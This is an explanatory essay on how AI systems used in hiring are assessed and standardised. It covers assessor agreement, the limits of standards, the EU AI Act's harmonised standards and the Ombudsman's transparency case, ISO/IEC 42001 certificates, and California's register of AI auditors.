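Assessors can agree and still be wrong. If both of the department's assessors use a checklist that omits screen readers, they will both pass an upload page that blind applicants cannot use. Similarly limited checks may explain the positive conclusions in the first platform audits. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented their procedures, and audit firms can easily agree that a document exists. If both assessors pass every system, kappa cannot be calculated, because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

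Expert consensus can also differ from what happens in practice. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by kappa, was 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. They ranked misinformation thirteenth, and it came second. The experts' consensus alone does not show that they are right about prompt injection, but they may be, since victims may not notice or report an attack, and a rare attack can be very damaging.

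Planting known faults, as California's agency could do to test its applicants, would also expose technical mistakes that assessors share. Two assessors who find the same 3 of 10 faults agree perfectly, but both are poor at the job. For a question such as whether a rejection letter is degrading, the department could also ask rejected applicants to judge the letter. If the assessors all find it acceptable but most applicants find it humiliating, the department should reconsider the assessors' standard.

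## What can and cannot be standardised

Making two assessors follow the same standard may not settle their disagreement about the ranking system. A standard can fix the procedure, the evidence, the meaning of terms such as "fair", and the acceptable level of risk. Most AI standards do much more to fix the procedure and evidence than the other two, so assessors can follow one exactly and still reach opposite verdicts.

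Suppose a standard requires two assessors to test a hiring system on 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and then to have recruiters reread the low-scored ones. The assessors get identical results. Of every 100 qualified applicants with a career break, the system wrongly puts 6 below the cut-off for interviews, and the recruiters correct 4 of these errors. The first assessor approves the system because recent experience matters in the job, so a small penalty for a break is fair. The second refuses to approve it because the penalty falls mainly on women who cared for relatives.

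The standard could define the disputed term, for example by calling a penalty unfair unless the employer can show that the feature predicts job performance. Without that evidence, both assessors must accept that the 2 remaining rejections are unfair. But the first assessor may still approve the system, since recruiters working without software used to reject 5 such applicants in 100. The second may reply that the vendor could remove employment dates and bring the system's figure close to zero.

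| What the standard fixes | A possible rule for the ranking system | What assessors can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Test before launch and after every change of model | Which tests to run |
| Evidence | Score 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break | Whether the gap in scores is unfair |
| Meaning of terms | A penalty is unfair unless the feature predicts job performance | How many unfair rejections are too many |
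| Acceptable risk | At most 1 qualified applicant in 100 may lose an interview because of a career break | Whether the limit is right |

### Arguments against a common standard

One objection to fixing the weights of different values in a standard is that reasonable people weigh them differently, so the standard would present one view as a technical fact. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree on such questions, partly because their life experience affects how much weight they give each consideration. For example, a recruiter who has seen good candidates lost to slow hiring may care most about speed, while a trade union official who has represented carers may care most about career breaks.

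Ethical terms also need interpretation in context. Giving every applicant 30 minutes for an online exercise treats them all the same, but is unfair to someone whose screen reader doubles the time the exercise takes. If fairness were defined as equal treatment, this time limit would count as fair. A definition based on one statistical measure would conflict with other measures whenever the groups' base rates differ.

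A third difficulty is that some harms may have no common scale. Suppose the department compares a system that explains every score but keeps CVs for 24 months with one that explains nothing but deletes CVs after a week. The team judges neither better. If the two were equal, a tiny improvement to the first, such as keeping CVs for 23 months, would make it better. But the team might still reasonably say neither is better. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. Other philosophers think people in this position are only unsure how to weigh the two, or that "better" is vague.

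A standard can avoid part of the trade-off between privacy and explanation by setting a separate minimum for each. For example, it could require an explanation for every rejected applicant and deletion of personal data within six months. If no system on the market meets both minimums, the department must still choose which one to relax.

Vendors can meet a fixed target without improving outcomes. If the four-fifths rule became a pass mark, a vendor whose tool selected too few women might pass by adding the next 15 women on the list. But if the tool labels those 15 "borderline" and recruiters give each a five-minute interview, the employer may hire no more women than before. A regulator could also count job offers, but that would give the vendor another target to aim at.

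### What courts and sentencing rules suggest

Courts have long applied terms as open as "fair". In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. He argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. Courts have since applied similar tests to drivers, doctors and manufacturers without needing a numerical definition of prudence.

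Courts can apply open terms consistently without a formula, which is a good answer to the claim that nobody can do so with ethical terms. But judges publish reasons, losing parties can appeal, and later courts follow earlier decisions. AI assessors mostly lack these controls. An assessor who reports only that a system is "sufficiently fair" is using an open term without any of them.

Consistency also matters for its own sake. A job applicant has a legitimate complaint if the employer's assessor passed a system that a stricter assessor would have stopped. A vendor can complain if its system fails and a competitor's system with the same faults passes.

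A common standard can make decisions considerably more consistent, though still far from uniform, as American sentencing shows. From 1987, federal judges had to use guidelines that set a range of months in prison based on the offence and the criminal record. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% to about 11% under the guidelines.

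The same guidelines also made an unjust rule apply more consistently. Congress had decided in 1986 to treat one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and the guidelines used this ratio to calculate sentences. Judges who followed them gave much longer sentences to crack offenders, most of whom were Black. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. A national rule that accepted a penalty for career breaks could do similar damage, because it would remove the disagreement that might have exposed the problem.

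Procedural requirements are easier to defend because people who disagree about fairness can accept them. An inspector can check that the department tested the system before launch, consulted disability organisations, gave reasons to rejected applicants and put someone in charge who could say no. These checks also catch some of the worst cases, such as a department that never tested the system. They are weak evidence about a department that completed every step but ignored the results.

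### What the EU's committee is writing

The EU has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal force. It does this through harmonised standards, which recognised European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. For the AI Act, most of this work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee that two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021.

By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The drafts cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. One of the published standards sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. It may help a department decide whom to trust with an ethical judgement, but a person still has to make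 that judgement.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the Act and covers a provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 14 October.

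That publication gives a standard its legal benefit. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. An authority that disagrees must find grounds to overcome the presumption. A vendor can choose another method, but must then show that it is good enough. EN 18286 would not help the vendor of the ranking system defend its scores for women, because that standard covers the company's quality management.

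The European Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*. This check matters because the standards organisations could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as the blogger adamleonsmith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

Little time remains for the other standards. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as its planned publication date. If the Commission again took three months to cite it, providers would have about three months before the duties for hiring systems start on 2 December 2027.

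To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to let a delayed draft skip its final vote if national members support it at the comment stage. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure, and adds that comments on such a draft will be dealt with in the next version. A standard could therefore gain legal effect with a gap that a disability organisation had already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster process could undermine consensus.

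### Who should define fundamental rights

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act, unlike earlier EU laws on data and online platforms, takes its method from product safety law. The method works well for a toaster because engineers can measure how hot the casing gets and doctors know what temperature burns skin. But a committee cannot determine by measurement how much disadvantage to carers is compatible with the right to non-discrimination.

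In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that a few large companies dominate the committee. It wanted the public to be able to read the minutes and to know which organisations the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent.

The European Commission replied that the work needs technical and industrial expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. But an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry, so that figure does not settle the dispute. The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission could not look up their employers.

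Attendance also costs money. The consumer organisation ANEC receives on average €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on standards of every kind, and it has to pay for experts in all of the committee's working groups out of that sum. A large technology company could spend as much on AI standards alone. Outsiders still have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and European trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

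The legal argument depends on when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are different because they have no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

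The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman 2026, case record), but asked the Commission to be more open. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman 2026) announced the request two days later. The request is reasonable because someone who reads only the finished standard cannot see which safeguards the committee rejected or who opposed them, and by then companies may already be relying on it.

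A committee of appointed experts would still lack a mandate from voters if it published its minutes. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be provided for by law and to be proportionate, and critics can fairly say that such a committee should not decide what is proportionate.

In practice, the committee has mostly left this decision to providers. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights is only guidance. The vendor of the ranking system would therefore decide how many unfair rejections are acceptable. If the Commission cited the standard in its present form, the vendor could gain a presumption of conformity using a limit that nobody outside the company had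 approved. An authority could still challenge the limit, but usually only after the system had begun rejecting people.

Leaving providers to decide what level of risk is "acceptable" seems worse than leaving it to the standards committee, which at least includes trade unions and consumer groups. But the Commission's criteria for reviewing standards make this hard to avoid. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. Setting an acceptable level would interpret the law, so a standard that avoids doing so leaves the choice to providers.

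The Commission could set the levels itself in "common specifications", which the Act allows. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. The European Parliament and member states can also object formally to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many vendors will offer buyers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. To earn one, a company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the effects of its systems on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks whether the company does these things.

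The certificate is useful evidence about the company. A certified vendor should know who approved the ranking system and where to find its impact assessment, and it should have a process for handling complaints. A buyer can reasonably expect such a vendor to notice and fix problems faster than one that keeps no records.

The certificate is much weaker evidence about the ranking system. The certification body does not have to send manipulated CVs to the model or calculate impact ratios. The company also chooses the certificate's scope, which might cover the team that builds customer-service chatbots but not the team that builds hiring software. The standard sets no maximum for unfair rejections, so a vendor could record the penalty for career breaks, rate it as tolerable, have a manager sign the decision and keep its certificate.

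The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management under the AI Act and found it unsuitable. The two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a vendor no presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management requirement. The department should ask to see the scope of any certificate, the list of controls the vendor excluded, and the impact assessment and test results for the product it is buying.

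### Ways to settle what standards leave open

Several other methods could decide questions that process standards leave to the vendor or the assessor.

| Method | Procedure | Evidence | Meaning of terms | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process standards | Settle most of it | Settle some of it | Settle little | Leave it to the provider |
| Published precedents | Settle little | Show what earlier assessors relied on | Settle it gradually | Settle it for similar cases |
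| Structured ethical arguments | Settle the form of the argument | Link each item to a claim | The author proposes, critics respond | The author proposes, critics respond |
| Public panels | Settle little | Settle little | Advise on a particular use | Advise on a particular use |
| Thresholds set by legislatures | Settle some of it | Must define what to measure | Settle it by choosing the measure | Settle it |

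**Precedents** would work much as they do in court. If an earlier decision rejected a system because it penalised career breaks, a later vendor whose system did the same would have to fix the fault or explain why its case differs. The case database planned in China's pilot could serve this purpose. This method handles context well because each decision comes with its facts, but it is slow, and a poor early decision can mislead many later assessors. Vendors would also have to accept publication, which they may resist if the facts reveal how their product works.

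**Structured arguments** come from safety engineering, where a company claims that its product is safe and links that claim to supporting claims and evidence. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter et al., 2023) adapts this method to ethics. The main claim in an ethics argument is that using the system is ethically acceptable in its intended context. Supporting claims concern the system's benefits, its harms, people's autonomy, and whether the benefits and burdens are shared fairly.

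For the ranking system, one supporting claim might be that recruiters reread every low-scored CV. A trade union could challenge that claim with logs showing that the average rereading takes ten seconds, without disputing the rest of the argument. The critics may still reject the main claim, but everyone can see where the two sides disagree.

People who write safety or ethical arguments tend to argue for the answer they want. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a written safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. An ethical argument needs a critic with access to the evidence and a reason to look for faults, because otherwise it may only repeat the seller's claims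 at greater length.

**Public panels** bring in people with no stake in the product. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in two medical scenarios, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. This supports the argument from context, since the same people weighed the two values differently for different uses.

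A panel could help the department decide whether to buy a slightly less accurate system that gives applicants clear reasons. But a panel of 36 people cannot speak for a country, and its advice is not binding. That advice may also depend on which experts the organisers invite, so the department should publish the briefing material.

Legislatures have the authority to set limits, and they often fix one number for a risk that rises gradually. Many countries make it an offence to drive above a set blood alcohol level, although no driver suddenly becomes dangerous at that level. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone can find out what it is, and voters can replace the people who set it. A legislature could similarly limit the share of qualified applicants who lose an interview because of a career break. This approach would not work for a humiliating rejection letter, because there is nothing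 comparable to measure.

The department could combine these methods, using process standards to make sure the tests happen, a panel to help weigh the results, and a structured argument to show outsiders how it reached its decision. None of these should be able to override a limit set by law.

### Auditors before standards

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the state's bill to register AI auditors, reports that Californian business groups considered the proposal premature because, in their view, comprehensive standards, qualified auditors and clear oversight did not yet exist. The groups, which included the California Chamber of Commerce, predicted costly and inconsistent audits that could damage trust in AI and in auditing. The state's accountancy board also expected inconsistency in who did the audits and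 how.

They had a point about the bill's text, which told auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards". That is of little help if the industry has none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A vendor could publicise a registered auditor's favourable report even if the auditor had used a poor method.

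But the groups also described the bill as requiring audits, when it covered only audits that another law required. A register burdens companies much less than a duty to be audited. It also helps to produce the missing standards, because auditors must submit their procedures and the agency can then compare them and see which methods find real faults.

The bill's author compared AI audits with financial ones, and the history of financial auditing offers some support for requiring audits before standards are settled. American securities laws made audits compulsory for many companies in the 1930s, before the profession had agreed formal auditing standards. In 1938 it emerged that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock because normal practice did not require it. The profession changed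 its procedures the following year and adopted general auditing standards in 1948.

The standards grew out of practice, but investors lost money in the process. Common practice can also be too lax. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the two tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs at the time had none either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor who never tests an upload page with a screen reader should not be excused because competitors don't either.

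Waiting for standards can also leave people unprotected. The EU postponed its duties for hiring systems by 16 months, largely because the standards were late, and applicants lack those protections in the meantime. The argument that regulation is premature is therefore much stronger against giving audits legal weight than against registering auditors. California's register opens in 2029, which gives the agency time to have several auditors examine the same test system, publish what each one missed, and base its first standards on the results.
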